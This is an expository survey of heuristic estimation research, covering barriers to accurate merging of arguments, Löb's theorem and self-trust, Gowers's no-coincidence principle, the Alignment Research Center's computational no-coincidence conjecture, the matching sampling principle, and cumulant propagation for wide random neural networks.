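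The proof takes a logical formula made of three-part clauses, like the one in Neyman's proof about fast estimators, and turns it into two arguments. For each of the three places in each clause, the construction uses four Gaussian variables and two of the ways of pairing them, one for "true" and the other for "false". The first argument covers the pairings that give each logical variable the same value wherever it appears. The second covers the pairings that make every clause true, even if they make a logical variable true in one clause and false in another. Both arguments cover a pairing exactly when it describes an assignment that satisfies the formula.

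With ten clauses there are 120 Gaussian variables, and the second argument covers 7¹⁰ pairings, or about 282 million. The argument is still easy to evaluate because it is a product of ten brackets with seven terms each. But the number of pairings that belong to both sets equals the number of ways to satisfy the formula, and counting those is the same infeasible problem as in Neyman's proof.

The theorem rules out only a fast way to find the best weighted sum. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other fast method produces an accurate merge either. They also tried to achieve approximate accuracy by drawing random pairings from one argument and checking how many belong to the other. This works in reasonable time unless some arguments nearly duplicate one another. If two huge sets differ by a single pairing, the method can take exponentially long. They think a variant of regression would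 avoid the slowdown but would probably lose approximate self-accuracy.

A fast program probably cannot meet the accuracy requirement even on this problem, which was meant to be an easy case. However, a good estimator may not need exact regression weights, and merging these arguments roughly might still give a useful estimate.

### Second barrier: permanents

The second problem is to estimate the permanent of a matrix. Regression is easy to carry out here, but as the section on cumulant propagation described, the best weighted sum of the row, column and matrix estimates can be negative for a matrix without negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative. The more natural merge, which multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the matrix estimate, avoids this but fails the test of accuracy.

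The failure appears in 2 × 2 matrices whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are sixteen such matrices, and their permanents average 0.5. The table counts 0/0 as 0. Its last row replaces the matrix estimate with one based on drawing distinct entries, much like the correction for repeated edges in the graph example.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
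| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Row estimate | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Row × column / matrix | 0.41 | 0.034 |
| The same, with distinct entries | 0.47 | 0.008 |

The first two estimators have an average error of 0 and are self-accurate. The two merged estimators are too low on average but much closer to the truth. An estimator that ignores the matrix and always returns 0.5 passes both tests, and the best estimator in the table fails the test of zero average error.

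Requiring accuracy with respect to more predictors would rule out the constant, since the row estimate, for example, predicts the constant's errors. But it would not favor the merged estimators. Christiano and colleagues explain that accuracy concerns what one can gain by adding corrections, whereas the natural merge multiplies them. They could make regression give non-negative answers by returning a constant for every matrix without negative entries, but this would discard all the information the three arguments give about those matrices.

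Christiano and colleagues' most general objection is that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. The row estimate is right on average for Gaussian matrices and for matrices of coin flips, but a reasoner usually faces one particular matrix with no stated distribution. They conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the two self-referential properties. They still think a good estimator should satisfy some formal version of the principle, but they had not found a version that satisfied them.

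The average squared error is a more direct test than accuracy for someone who mainly wants small errors. The Alignment Research Center's later work on competing with sampling also evaluates estimators by the size of their errors, though this too requires choosing a distribution.

### What circuits can and cannot settle

Linearity and respect for proofs need no distribution, and people can often test them without knowing the true answer. For example, an estimator might estimate the fraction of inputs on which a Boolean circuit outputs 1. Fixing the first input bit at 0 or at 1 gives two smaller circuits, and linearity requires the estimate for the whole circuit to be the average of the estimates for these two. Anyone could run this check on a circuit built from SHA-256.

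Neyman's algorithm for circuits, from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, chooses arbitrarily among the values that fit its constraints. Two versions of it could therefore pass every such check and still give different estimates for the same circuit, and the checks would not show which estimate was closer to the truth.

Neyman does not expect the useful arguments about complicated systems to be proofs. He includes respect for proofs because it is easy to state formally and forces the language of arguments to be very expressive. He describes it as necessary for that purpose but perhaps not sufficient.

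The thesis suggests further conditions that might narrow the choice. Iterated estimation is one. Another, "pulling out known factors", applies when Π′ is a subset of Π:

Ẽ(Ẽ(X, Π′) × Y, Π) = Ẽ(X, Π′) × Ẽ(Y, Π).

An estimator that has all the arguments behind an earlier estimate should treat that estimate as a known number. If it earlier estimated a digit as 5, its estimate of the digit times Y should be five times its estimate of Y. Like the others, this condition is hard to use because it requires the estimator to reason about its own output. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that some additional property, together with linearity and respect for proofs, would allow only reasonable estimators.

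### Löb's theorem and self-trust

A reasoner that can't repeat all its past work has to rely on its earlier conclusions, and when it plans, it has to rely on its future ones. Proof systems face a famous limit on this kind of self-trust. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on the 2024 paper describes a heuristic estimator as a generalized proof verifier, which raises the question of whether the same limit applies to estimators.

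Suppose T is a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic. To establish that everything it proves is true, T would have to prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this for a given φ only when it already proves φ. For example, T can prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it already proves the conjecture.

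The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ, and hence that adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that T contradicts "φ is false", so T proves φ.

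Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when T must prove, for all texts π at once, "if the verifier accepts π as a proof of φ, then φ". Christiano and colleagues note that one can prove this implication for any specific π. If the verifier accepts π, then π itself proves φ. If it rejects π, a record of the check shows that the condition is false, so the implication holds.

Iterated estimation requires only that an estimator's present estimate of its later estimate equal its present estimate of the quantity. The estimator need not guarantee that its later estimates will be right. If it gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 98%, it can allow that its later probability may be higher or lower, and that the conjecture may be false whatever that later probability is. Löb's argument needs a proved implication, but iterated estimation involves only an equation between two estimates, so the obstacle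 may not apply. This does not show that an estimator with all the desired properties exists.

A stronger form of trust causes problems. Suppose φ states "the estimator's later probability for φ will be below 1/2", and the estimator takes this into account. If it fully trusted its later probabilities, it would have to give φ a probability below 1/2 conditional on the later probability being below 1/2, even though φ is true in that case. It would also have to give φ a probability of at least 1/2 conditional on the later probability being at least 1/2, when φ is false.

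Logical induction avoids this contradiction and achieves a form of self-trust in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's current price for a statement gets arbitrarily close, over time, to its current expectation of the price on a chosen later day. One can see why with a bundle of a hundred one-cent bets. The first bet pays out if the later price is above 1 cent, the second if it is above 2 cents, and so on, so the bundle pays roughly the later price. If the statement costs 40 cents today and the bundle costs 55, a trader can buy the statement and sell the bundle. On the later day the trader sells the statement for about what the bundle pays out, and keeps about 15 cents whatever the later price is. If such gaps kept appearing, an efficient trader could exploit them without limit.

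Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version, closely resembling error orthogonality, in which each error is multiplied by a weight that depends on prices up to the later day. Their self-trust theorem is roughly that if the reasoner supposes its later price for a statement will be above 90 cents, its price today on that supposition should be at least about 90 cents. The theorem replaces the sharp cutoff at 90 cents with a gradual one, so it does not apply to the supposition that made φ paradoxical. For sentences that say their own price today is below 50 cents, the prices tend to 50 cents, and no efficient trader can profit from knowing which side of 50 cents they fall on.

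If the axioms neither prove nor refute their own consistency, a logical inductor doesn't become certain of it, even in the limit. Since the criterion allows any prices on a finite number of days, a logical inductor could also price both a false statement on day 23 and the bundle for day 24 at 90 cents. The two prices would agree, and a trader who knew the statement was false couldn't collect until it was disproved.

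## Does a surprising mathematical fact always have a reason?

Suppose an estimator is given every available argument about a true statement and still assigns it a probability of 0. Either the estimator failed to use an argument it should have used, or the statement is true by pure coincidence, with no reason that could be described in an argument. If mathematics contains no large coincidences without reasons, this should never happen to a good estimator.

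Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, argues that mathematicians already rely on this assumption. They have to judge whether a statement is likely to be true before they spend months trying to prove it, and he thinks these judgements are really about whether certain reasons exist.

### Why mathematicians believe that π is normal

A number is normal if every string of digits turns up in its decimal expansion as often as it would among random digits. Each digit appears a tenth of the time, each pair of digits a hundredth of the time, and so on. Mathematicians are extremely confident that π is normal, but nobody has even ruled out that its digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on.

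By the time Gowers wrote, computers had calculated 62.8 trillion digits of π without any sign of a pattern. His own argument is that if π were not normal, there would have to be some reason for the bias, and almost all the reasons he can imagine would make it show up clearly within the first million digits.

Gowers finds the second step slightly less convincing, because some patterns last a long time and then stop. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, so someone who calculated it to twelve decimal places could reasonably conclude that it was a whole number. The reason for the near miss is that the number equals 640,320³ + 744 plus extremely small further terms. But for π not to be normal, a pattern would have to start after trillions of digits without one, and he finds it very hard to imagine what a proof of that could look like.

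### Pólya's patterns

Gowers bases his account of how evidence changes such beliefs on a 1954 book by George Pólya. In one of Pólya's patterns, A implies B, and B turns out to be true. This makes A much more credible if B was very improbable in itself, but only a little more credible if B was probable anyway. Both results follow from Bayes's rule, which in this case is

P(A | B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)).

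Suppose A starts with a 50% chance of being true. Learning B raises this to 99% if B had a 1% chance of being true without A, but only to 53% if that chance was 90%.

Goldbach's conjecture implies that 10,000,000 is the sum of two primes. Checking this hardly supports the conjecture, because there are so many primes below ten million that some pair would almost certainly add up to it even if the conjecture were false. Counting the pairs is much more informative. A random model of the primes predicts roughly how many pairs each even number has, including that multiples of 3 have about twice as many as other even numbers, and the tabulated counts match closely. Such precise predictions would probably fail if the primes did not behave like the model, and if the primes do behave like it, Goldbach's conjecture is almost certainly true.

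Gowers calls this reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian" because mathematicians use vague degrees of belief instead of numbers. Another problem is that Bayes's rule needs a starting probability but doesn't supply one. Good's weakened axioms had the same problem.

### Probabilities of reasons

To fill the gap, Gowers treats a statement as a member of a class. He took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰ and added 1,000,000, which gave him 1,006,441. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, and nothing about his procedure favored primes or avoided them. Before checking, it was therefore reasonable to give this number a 7% chance of being prime. (It is prime.)

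It is less obvious what class "π is normal" belongs to. Gowers assesses the probability that there is a reason for π not to be normal, instead of the probability that the statement is true. This depends on his no-coincidence principle, that if "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it. If π contained only finitely many 7s, for example, there would have to be an explanation. Experience suggests that few statements of this type have such explanations, and that the explanations usually have visible effects early. On this reading, "π is almost certainly normal" means that a reason for π not to be normal would be very unusual.

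Gowers generalizes this to a "no-miracle principle" for cases without natural probabilities. Checking that two given primes multiply to 35,873,023 is easy, but finding them from the product is much harder. If P = NP, a computer can quickly find solutions to any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Gowers considers this outrageous enough to need an explanation, and is confident that none exists.

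Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has pointed out that the no-coincidence principle is different from induction. Suppose 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s. That would be 10,000 more 3s than expected, when a typical deviation is 300. By induction, we would expect 11% among later digits too. The principle implies only that there is a reason for the excess, which might not affect later digits. If the excess continued for no reason, induction would have succeeded and the principle would be false.

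Gowers supports the principle with the experience of mathematicians and offers no further justification. He finds it "rather mysterious" that it works so well.

### Natural statements

The principle needs restriction, because with enough effort one can make any result look like a coincidence. The 20th to 25th decimal places of π are 626433. That string had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing there, but so did every other six-digit string. Gowers would have been surprised by 000000, which has a much simpler description. He therefore counts an event as a miracle only if it was very unlikely given what we knew beforehand and has a simple, natural description.

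Naturalness also affects what we can learn from experiments. Gowers invents a rival to Goldbach's conjecture, in which no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is the sum of two primes but every other even number greater than 2 is. All the computations so far agree with the rival because they stop far below the first exception, but nobody would take them as support for it. The rival is false if the primes simply continue to follow their expected pattern, while a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would require an extraordinary departure from that pattern at some large number.

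According to Gowers, descriptions are more natural when they contain fewer arbitrary constants, such as the 1,000,000,000 in the rival conjecture. But what looks natural depends on what one knows. Straight lines joining every pair of n points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n from 1 to 5. Doubling looks like the natural rule, but someone who works out that the number of regions can't exceed n⁴ will rule it out, because doubling eventually grows faster, and look for a polynomial instead. The only polynomial of degree 4 or less that fits all five values gives 31 for six points, which is correct.

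### Soundness

Christiano and colleagues propose a formal counterpart of the principle, and it does not require a definition of naturalness. They imagine that twin primes stop appearing beyond some point. After enough failed predictions, it would be foolish to keep betting on the Hardy–Littlewood formula. They ask whether there would have to be an overlooked deductive argument that would have revised the estimate.

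They call a statement φ heuristically implausible if, for every ε > 0, someone can give arguments that bring its estimate below ε, and no further arguments can bring it back above ε. Otherwise φ is plausible. An estimator is sound if every true statement is plausible, which they write as

inf sup Ẽ(φ) > 0 for every true φ.

One can picture a critic who chooses arguments to minimize the estimate (inf) and a defender who then adds arguments to maximize it (sup). Soundness means that each true statement has a positive level to which the defender can always restore the estimate.

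This condition is very demanding for claims about all whole numbers. If an estimator gives each case of such a claim a 99.9% chance and treats the cases as independent, it gives the whole claim a probability of 0. So for every true claim of this form, a sound estimator must accept some argument that failures become rare very quickly. Goldbach's conjecture has such an argument, because larger even numbers have more chances to be the sum of two primes. Christiano and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove an interesting estimator sound, because the proof would have to rule out large coincidences throughout mathematics.

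An estimator can also be sound for uninteresting reasons. A logical inductor assigns a limiting probability of 0 only to statements that the axioms refute. An estimator that always accepts the longest argument is sound because the defender speaks last. One that learns from examples can regain confidence in any true general claim after enough confirmed cases. An estimator could also always reserve some probability for undiscovered structure, whether or not any exists. Soundness is therefore interesting only for deductive estimators that also have other good properties.

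### How small may the estimate be?

The estimated probability of some true statements must stay very low. Chaitin's Omega is the probability that a randomly chosen computer program eventually stops. Its binary digits are so irregular that the chance of any computable method guessing the first k of them falls roughly like 2⁻ᵏ. There are 1,048,576 possibilities for the first 20 digits, and we shouldn't expect an estimator to give the correct one much more than a one-in-a-million chance. But a statement of this kind has to list the digits, so less probable statements are also longer.

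Christiano and colleagues use this relation to strengthen soundness. If |φ| is the length of φ in bits, they expect a good estimator to satisfy

inf sup Ẽ(φ) > ε × 2^(−|φ|) for every true φ,

where ε is a small constant. To see why, suppose the estimates are well calibrated, and consider all the statements that fall below this limit. The expected number of true ones among them is at most the sum of ε × 2^(−|φ|) over all statements. If the encoding is chosen so that no statement is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−|φ|) add up to at most 1, so the expected number is at most ε. With ε = 1/1,000, there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding even a single exception anywhere in mathematics.

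### Why completeness is too much to ask

Soundness doesn't require an estimator to become confident of true statements. Completeness would require that for every true statement, there are arguments after which the estimate stays close to 1, whatever other arguments are added.

A self-referential statement rules this out. Let G state that no arguments will ever make the estimate of G stay close to 1. If some arguments did, G would be false, and the estimate of the true statement "not G" would stay close to 0, which violates completeness. If no arguments did, G would be a true statement whose estimate never stays close to 1, which also violates completeness.

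A sound estimator only has to avoid the first case. For example, it could keep its estimate of G at 1/2. G would then be true, and the estimate would be above 0. Christiano and colleagues know of no similar argument against soundness.

(They also apply the argument to a weaker form of completeness, in which a defender only has to be able to bring the estimate back towards 1. That doesn't work without a further assumption, because the estimator that sides with the longest argument satisfies the weaker form for every statement, true or false.)

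### Chebyshev's bias

Soundness implies that whenever someone finds an unexpected regularity in mathematics, some heuristic argument explains it. Christiano and colleagues informally test this prediction against Chebyshev's bias, the slight surplus of primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, which Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853. Below a million, 39,322 primes leave remainder 3 and 39,175 leave remainder 1. If we count the primes up to a limit, those with remainder 3 are ahead for more than 99% of limits, by a suitable measure. A simple heuristic argument would instead lead us to expect that neither remainder is favored.

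Christiano and colleagues believe that it took many decades for anyone to recognize the explanation. A more careful argument predicts that the two remainders balance when we count prime powers rather than only primes, with the square of a prime counting half as much as a prime. The square of any odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so more of the primes themselves must leave remainder 3 to balance the squares. There are 10 squares of odd primes below 1,000 and 167 below a million, so the primes with remainder 3 should be ahead by about 5 and 84. The actual lead fluctuates, and is 7 at 1,000 and 147 at a million.

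This argument relies on an unproven generalization of the Riemann hypothesis, but it still makes the bias unsurprising. Christiano and colleagues think that mathematicians have explained a significant majority of well-studied regularities this well, even though most areas are full of conjectures that everyone believes and nobody can prove. They would expect a thorough investigation of one of the remaining regularities to find an explanation within months or perhaps years. The best potential counterexample they know of is the consistency of strong axiom systems. They find it hard to tell whether there is a heuristic argument for that consistency, because they have no precise definition of an explanation.

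They don't think people have forgotten the failures, because a completely inexplicable regularity would be famous. That is a reasonable answer, but their estimate is still an impression, and the test currently depends on whether a paper leaves mathematicians feeling convinced.

### When an argument counts as a reason

Suppose a circuit has 8 input bits and outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs. If each output were like a coin flip, the probability of this would be 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 256 bits of surprise, where each bit halves the probability. Checking every input proves that the output is always 1 but doesn't explain why.

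To penalize such long arguments, Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a first attempt, measuring the quality of an argument π for a statement φ by

log₂ Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|.

With no argument, the score is −256 − 0 = −256. If each step of the complete check counts as one bit, the check removes all 256 bits of surprise but introduces another 256, so the score is still 0 − 256 = −256.

Length is a crude measure, because many steps in an argument are unsurprising. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center later proposed "surprise accounting", which adds the improbability of the features cited in an explanation to any surprise that remains. The total should be as small as possible.

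For example, suppose the circuit's last gate computes "v OR NOT v", where v is some complicated earlier value. Compare it with circuits whose last gate is equally likely to be AND or OR. The gate takes each of its two inputs at random from 16 earlier values, with an even chance of negating each one. Both inputs come from the same value with probability 1/16, which adds 4 bits. Exactly one of them is negated with probability 1/2, and the gate is an OR with probability 1/2, so these features add 1 bit each. Given all three features, the output is certain to be 1, so the explanation reduces the total from 256 bits to 6, however complicated v is. In a worked example from the Center, the final explanation of why a larger circuit outputs 1 on all 256 inputs takes 23 bits.

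These totals depend on which circuits we use for comparison. If the last gate could also have been an XOR, specifying OR would take about 1.6 bits instead of 1. Hilton acknowledges that the choice of comparison circuits is somewhat arbitrary and is one of the obstacles to formalizing the method.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Every gate in a reversible circuit gives different outputs for different inputs, so the circuit only rearranges the possible strings of bits. A reversible circuit C on 3n bits has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

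There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random rearrangement, each of their outputs would end in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Treating these events as independent, the probability that none of them happens is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ exp(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones.

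The conjecture states that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which takes a reversible circuit C and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

- For every C that has property P, there is some advice π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such advice exists.

The Center specifically suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits and the wires between layers are random.

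The advice is meant to point out structure that could explain why C has the property, but it need not prove that C has it. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. There are only 2ⁿ relevant cases, each violating P with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that the circuit has property P is about 37%, as it was for SHA-256 missing the all-zero output. The verifier has to accept the circuits of this type that have the property, and it may have to accept the others too because it can't distinguish them. It is allowed to accept both because very few random circuits leave their first n bits alone.

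If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would mean, for example, that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most computer scientists doubt. One can see the connection by building a circuit from any formula F with n variables. The circuit takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves z alone if x satisfies F, and flips every bit of z otherwise. When an input ends in n zeros, the output does too only if x satisfies F, so the circuit has property P exactly when F is unsatisfiable. (The Center's footnote has "satisfiable" here, which must be a slip.) The 99% requirement is easier to meet, because the verifier only has to recognize that a circuit is not typical of random ones.

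The Center arrived at this version after several failed attempts. It first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but many natural types of random circuit do that anyway, and a verifier could check for it by sampling, without any advice. It also tried counting triangles in random graphs. The principle was true there and in later extensions to other polygons and to permanents, but for reasons too simple to be interesting.

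### What would refute the conjecture

A refutation would have to show that every fast verifier either rejects some circuit with property P, no matter what short advice it receives, or accepts more than 1% of random circuits. A single inexplicable circuit would not be enough, because a verifier could be hard-coded to accept it.

A counterexample would need a supply of circuits that have the property but have neither a short, fast recipe nor any other short evidence that distinguishes them from random circuits. Finding a short recipe for building circuits that have the property for well-hidden reasons would also not be enough, because the recipe could itself serve as the advice. The verifier could follow it and check that it produces C. This check would accept few random circuits, since hardly any of them has a recipe much shorter than its own description.

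The Alignment Research Center thinks that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of set theory probably can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. It also thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason, such as a clever verifier based on sampling, than false for an unsatisfying reason. If it turned out to be true for such a reason, the center would revise the statement, so the conjecture is a less decisive test of the informal principle than its exact wording suggests.

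### Coincidences that may have no reason

In *Opinion 90*, Zeilberger (2008) compares the belief that "every coincidence must have a reason" to religious faith. He says that mathematicians ridicule people who find hidden messages in the Bible, but treat coincidences in their own work as significant. He accepts that the belief has led to deep mathematics, but thinks that many elegant facts are true "Just Because!" and calls them examples of "contingent beauty". One example is that 1828 appears twice in a row in the decimal expansion of e, 2.718281828...

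Hilton replies to this type of objection that the principle concerns only coincidences that are too unlikely for the length of their statement. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them should happen, and none of those needs a reason. The repetition in e had a chance of 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to about 13 bits, and specifying a constant, a position and a type of pattern can easily take that many. Gowers similarly finds a run of six 9s within the first 770 decimal places of π surprising but "not surprising enough to demand an explanation".

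Property P passes this test when n is large. For n = 20, one can describe any of the Center's random circuits in fewer than 240,000 bits, but the property has about 1.5 million bits of surprise. We should therefore not expect any of the possible circuits of that size to have the property by chance.

Another of Zeilberger's examples is that 25 is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees either five who all love each other or four who all hate each other. But the answer had to be some number, and nobody had a reason to single out 25 beforehand.

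Zeilberger's best example is a conjecture by Ira Gessel about paths on a grid. A very simple formula gives the number of paths of every length, although the counts for similar types of path are extremely complicated. Such a short formula would be extremely unlikely to give infinitely many correct counts by chance. Zeilberger and two colleagues proved the conjecture with a computer. He calls the proof ugly, and he offered $100 for a short proof by a human, hoping that nobody would win it.

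The computer's proof counts as a reason if reasons are judged by length, because it is finite and accounts for infinitely many cases, but not if a reason has to make people see why the answer is simple. Gowers's principle is closer to the second standard, since he is describing what satisfies mathematicians. The Center explicitly does not require explanations to be understandable to people, so Zeilberger's example is a much weaker objection to its version of the principle.

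### Truths without short proofs

DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, raises a more technical objection, arguing that an enormously long proof is not a good reason. If a thousand-digit number were a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, one could prove this by trying every smaller prime, but there are more than 10⁹⁹⁵ of them. He therefore considers a weaker form of Gowers's principle, in which every outrageous coincidence has a reasonably efficient proof.

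Assuming NP and coNP are different, every proof system has true logical formulas whose shortest proofs grow faster than any power of the formula's length. There are many such formulas, and adding axioms does not get rid of them unless each gets its own long axiom. There also seems to be no efficient way to recognize them. DeDeo finds it strange that mathematicians so consistently think about truths that do have efficient proofs.

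One explanation he considers is that the principle is false but useful. It would lead mathematicians to reject some true statements, but only ones they could not have proved anyway. Its apparent success would then be partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, and mathematicians might never enter whole areas of mathematics because the necessary lemmas look unreasonable.

A truth can also be unsurprising, and have a good reason, without having an efficient proof. Random formulas appear to be an example. Take 100 variables and 2,000 random three-part clauses like those in Neyman's proof. The expected number of assignments that satisfy all the clauses is 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁶. This calculation explains why the formula almost certainly can't be satisfied, but nobody knows a general way to give short proofs of such facts for large formulas with 20 clauses per variable.

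The same example works for reversible circuits. A circuit built from this formula as described above almost certainly has property P. A naive estimate would make that an outrageous coincidence, and proving it would require showing that nothing satisfies the formula. But the advice only has to describe how the circuit uses the formula, and given that description we should expect the property. The difficulty of proofs therefore does not refute the Center's conjecture.

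DeDeo objects that separating reasons from proofs would make the principle a poor guide for mathematicians, who can rarely use a lemma they believe but cannot prove. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants a proof, but it matters much less to a bounded reasoner who only needs a good estimate.

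## Can estimates from structure beat random sampling?

The no-coincidence conjecture concerns only whether someone can recognize unusual structure in a circuit, not estimating a quantity. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle sets a standard for mechanistic estimators of a computation's average output, which is to match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation.

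### Why sampling is a demanding yardstick

Averaging a program's outputs on N random inputs estimates its mean output with a typical error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single output. For a program that outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, σ is 0.5, so 100 runs give a typical error of 0.05 and 10,000 runs give 0.005. The error depends on the program only through σ, so the formula is the same whether the input has 20 bits or 20,000, and however much structure the program has.

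Unlike random sampling, deductive estimation isn't guaranteed to become more accurate the longer it runs. If it overlooks a relation, its error can stay the same. For example, a gate-by-gate calculation might give 0.5 for a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output is 0.49. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference whatever its cause, but a deductive estimator has to find the cause.

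Sampling is slow, since each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as many runs. It is also poor at rare events. If an event has a small probability p, the typical relative error after N runs is about 1/√(pN), so measuring a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% takes about 100 million runs. Knowing an event's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs. Suppose the event happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Sampling the event directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows the conditions can estimate their probabilities separately with a few million runs in total, then multiply them.

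### The matching sampling principle

In its average-case form, the principle is about random instances of some type of computation. Let M(c, x) be the output on input x, where c describes the instance, such as the weights of a random neural network. Let X_c be the average output over all x, and V_c the variance. The principle states that for every M there is a mechanistic estimator that, for every ε > 0, takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs and satisfies

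average over c of (Ẽ(X_c) − X_c)² ≤ ε² × average over c of V_c.

The right-hand side is the average squared error of 1/ε² samples.

The stronger form adds arbitrary parameters θ, such as the weights of a trained network. For every θ there must be some advice π, whose length is at most a constant multiple of θ's, such that Ẽ(X_c, π) meets the same condition. The instance c is still random. Without c, the advice could state the answer. If c can take 2¹⁰⁰ values, the advice has no room for all the answers, so it must contain more general information about θ. The Center does not require accuracy at every c, because c might itself encode a program with hidden structure, and the advice cannot depend on c.

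Random sampling satisfies every condition except the requirement to be mechanistic. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, so the general principle is not yet a mathematical statement that someone could prove or refute.

The argument for it returns to the circuit that averages 0.49. Such a large discrepancy from 0.5 could not arise by chance among 2¹⁰⁰ independent outputs, so it must have a reason. Perhaps several gates share an input, and the advice can specify the resulting correlation. Or perhaps only 10 of the 100 input bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 in 49% of the 1,024 cases that matter. The advice should then specify those ten bits, so the estimator can use its time to check cases.

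Suppose the estimator has time to check 512 of the cases. If it counts each unchecked case as ½, its typical error is half that of 512 random samples. This improvement is small, which is why the Center aims only to match sampling in general. It hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on highly structured systems, such as trained networks.

This argument presupposes the no-coincidence principle, since it assumes that every discrepancy too large for chance has a reason short enough to write down. It also gives no way to find the advice. A "train and explain" version of the principle therefore requires a second program that monitors the training of a network and writes the advice as it goes, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The accuracy condition then averages over the random choices made in training.

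Neither version requires the estimator to check the advice. Suppose someone tries many random functions and keeps the one whose average is furthest from ½. The function has no structure to point out, so the advice can contain only a claim that its average is unusual, which the estimator has to accept unchecked. The Center considers this acceptable and notes that checking such claims would take the estimator more time, by a factor of the length of θ.

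### Wide random networks

The most complete result so far concerns random neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to each sum. In most of the experiments this function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Each layer has n neurons, and there are L hidden layers between input and output. The weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard Gaussians.

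The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates each output's average over inputs. Much of the theory of random networks averages over the weights instead. That average is 0 for every output here, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive, but the averages over inputs for any one network are usually not 0.

The method is cumulant propagation, carried from layer to layer. The version that tracks means and covariances works as follows.

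- **Start.** Every input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all covariances between inputs are 0.
- **Weighted sums.** The means and covariances of the sums follow exactly from those of the previous layer. In the first hidden layer each sum has mean 0 and variance about 2. Because each sum adds up many small terms, it is close to Gaussian.
- **ReLU.** The algorithm treats each sum as exactly Gaussian and calculates the mean and variance of the result. For mean 0 and variance 2, these are 0.56 and 0.68. For two different neurons, it multiplies their covariance by each neuron's probability of being positive, which here is ½ × ½.
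- **Repeat.** A sum in the second layer is a weighted sum of first-layer values, so its estimated mean is 0.56 times the total of that neuron's weights. These means differ from neuron to neuron by about 0.8, and the algorithm carries them forward until it reaches the output.

The rule for covariances uses only the first term of a series. When two sums have mean 0 and a correlation of 0.1, the rule gives a covariance about 3% too low. Typical correlations are around 1/√n, or 0.06 for n = 256, so the error shrinks as networks get wider. But a neuron has a correlation of 1 with itself, which would make the rule's result 27% too low at any width, so the algorithm calculates variances separately.

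Versions that track third and fourth cumulants need a similar correction for every cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. Versions whose highest tracked order is odd also need one extra number that summarizes the next order. When Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm without these two adjustments, its error no longer fell as the width grew. Cumulant propagation without them, as in the 2022 version, was not enough to compete with sampling.

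### What the theorem guarantees

If K is the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks, the average squared error is at most a constant times 1/nᴷ. The basic algorithm takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. For K of 3 or more, a "factorized" version reduces this to about nᴷ by storing the largest set of cumulants in a compressed form, without changing the answer. Each random sample takes about n² operations, so sampling needs about nᴷ⁺² operations to reach the same error.

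| Highest cumulants tracked | Squared error | Basic version | Factorized version | Sampling to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| Second | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| Third | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| Fourth | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

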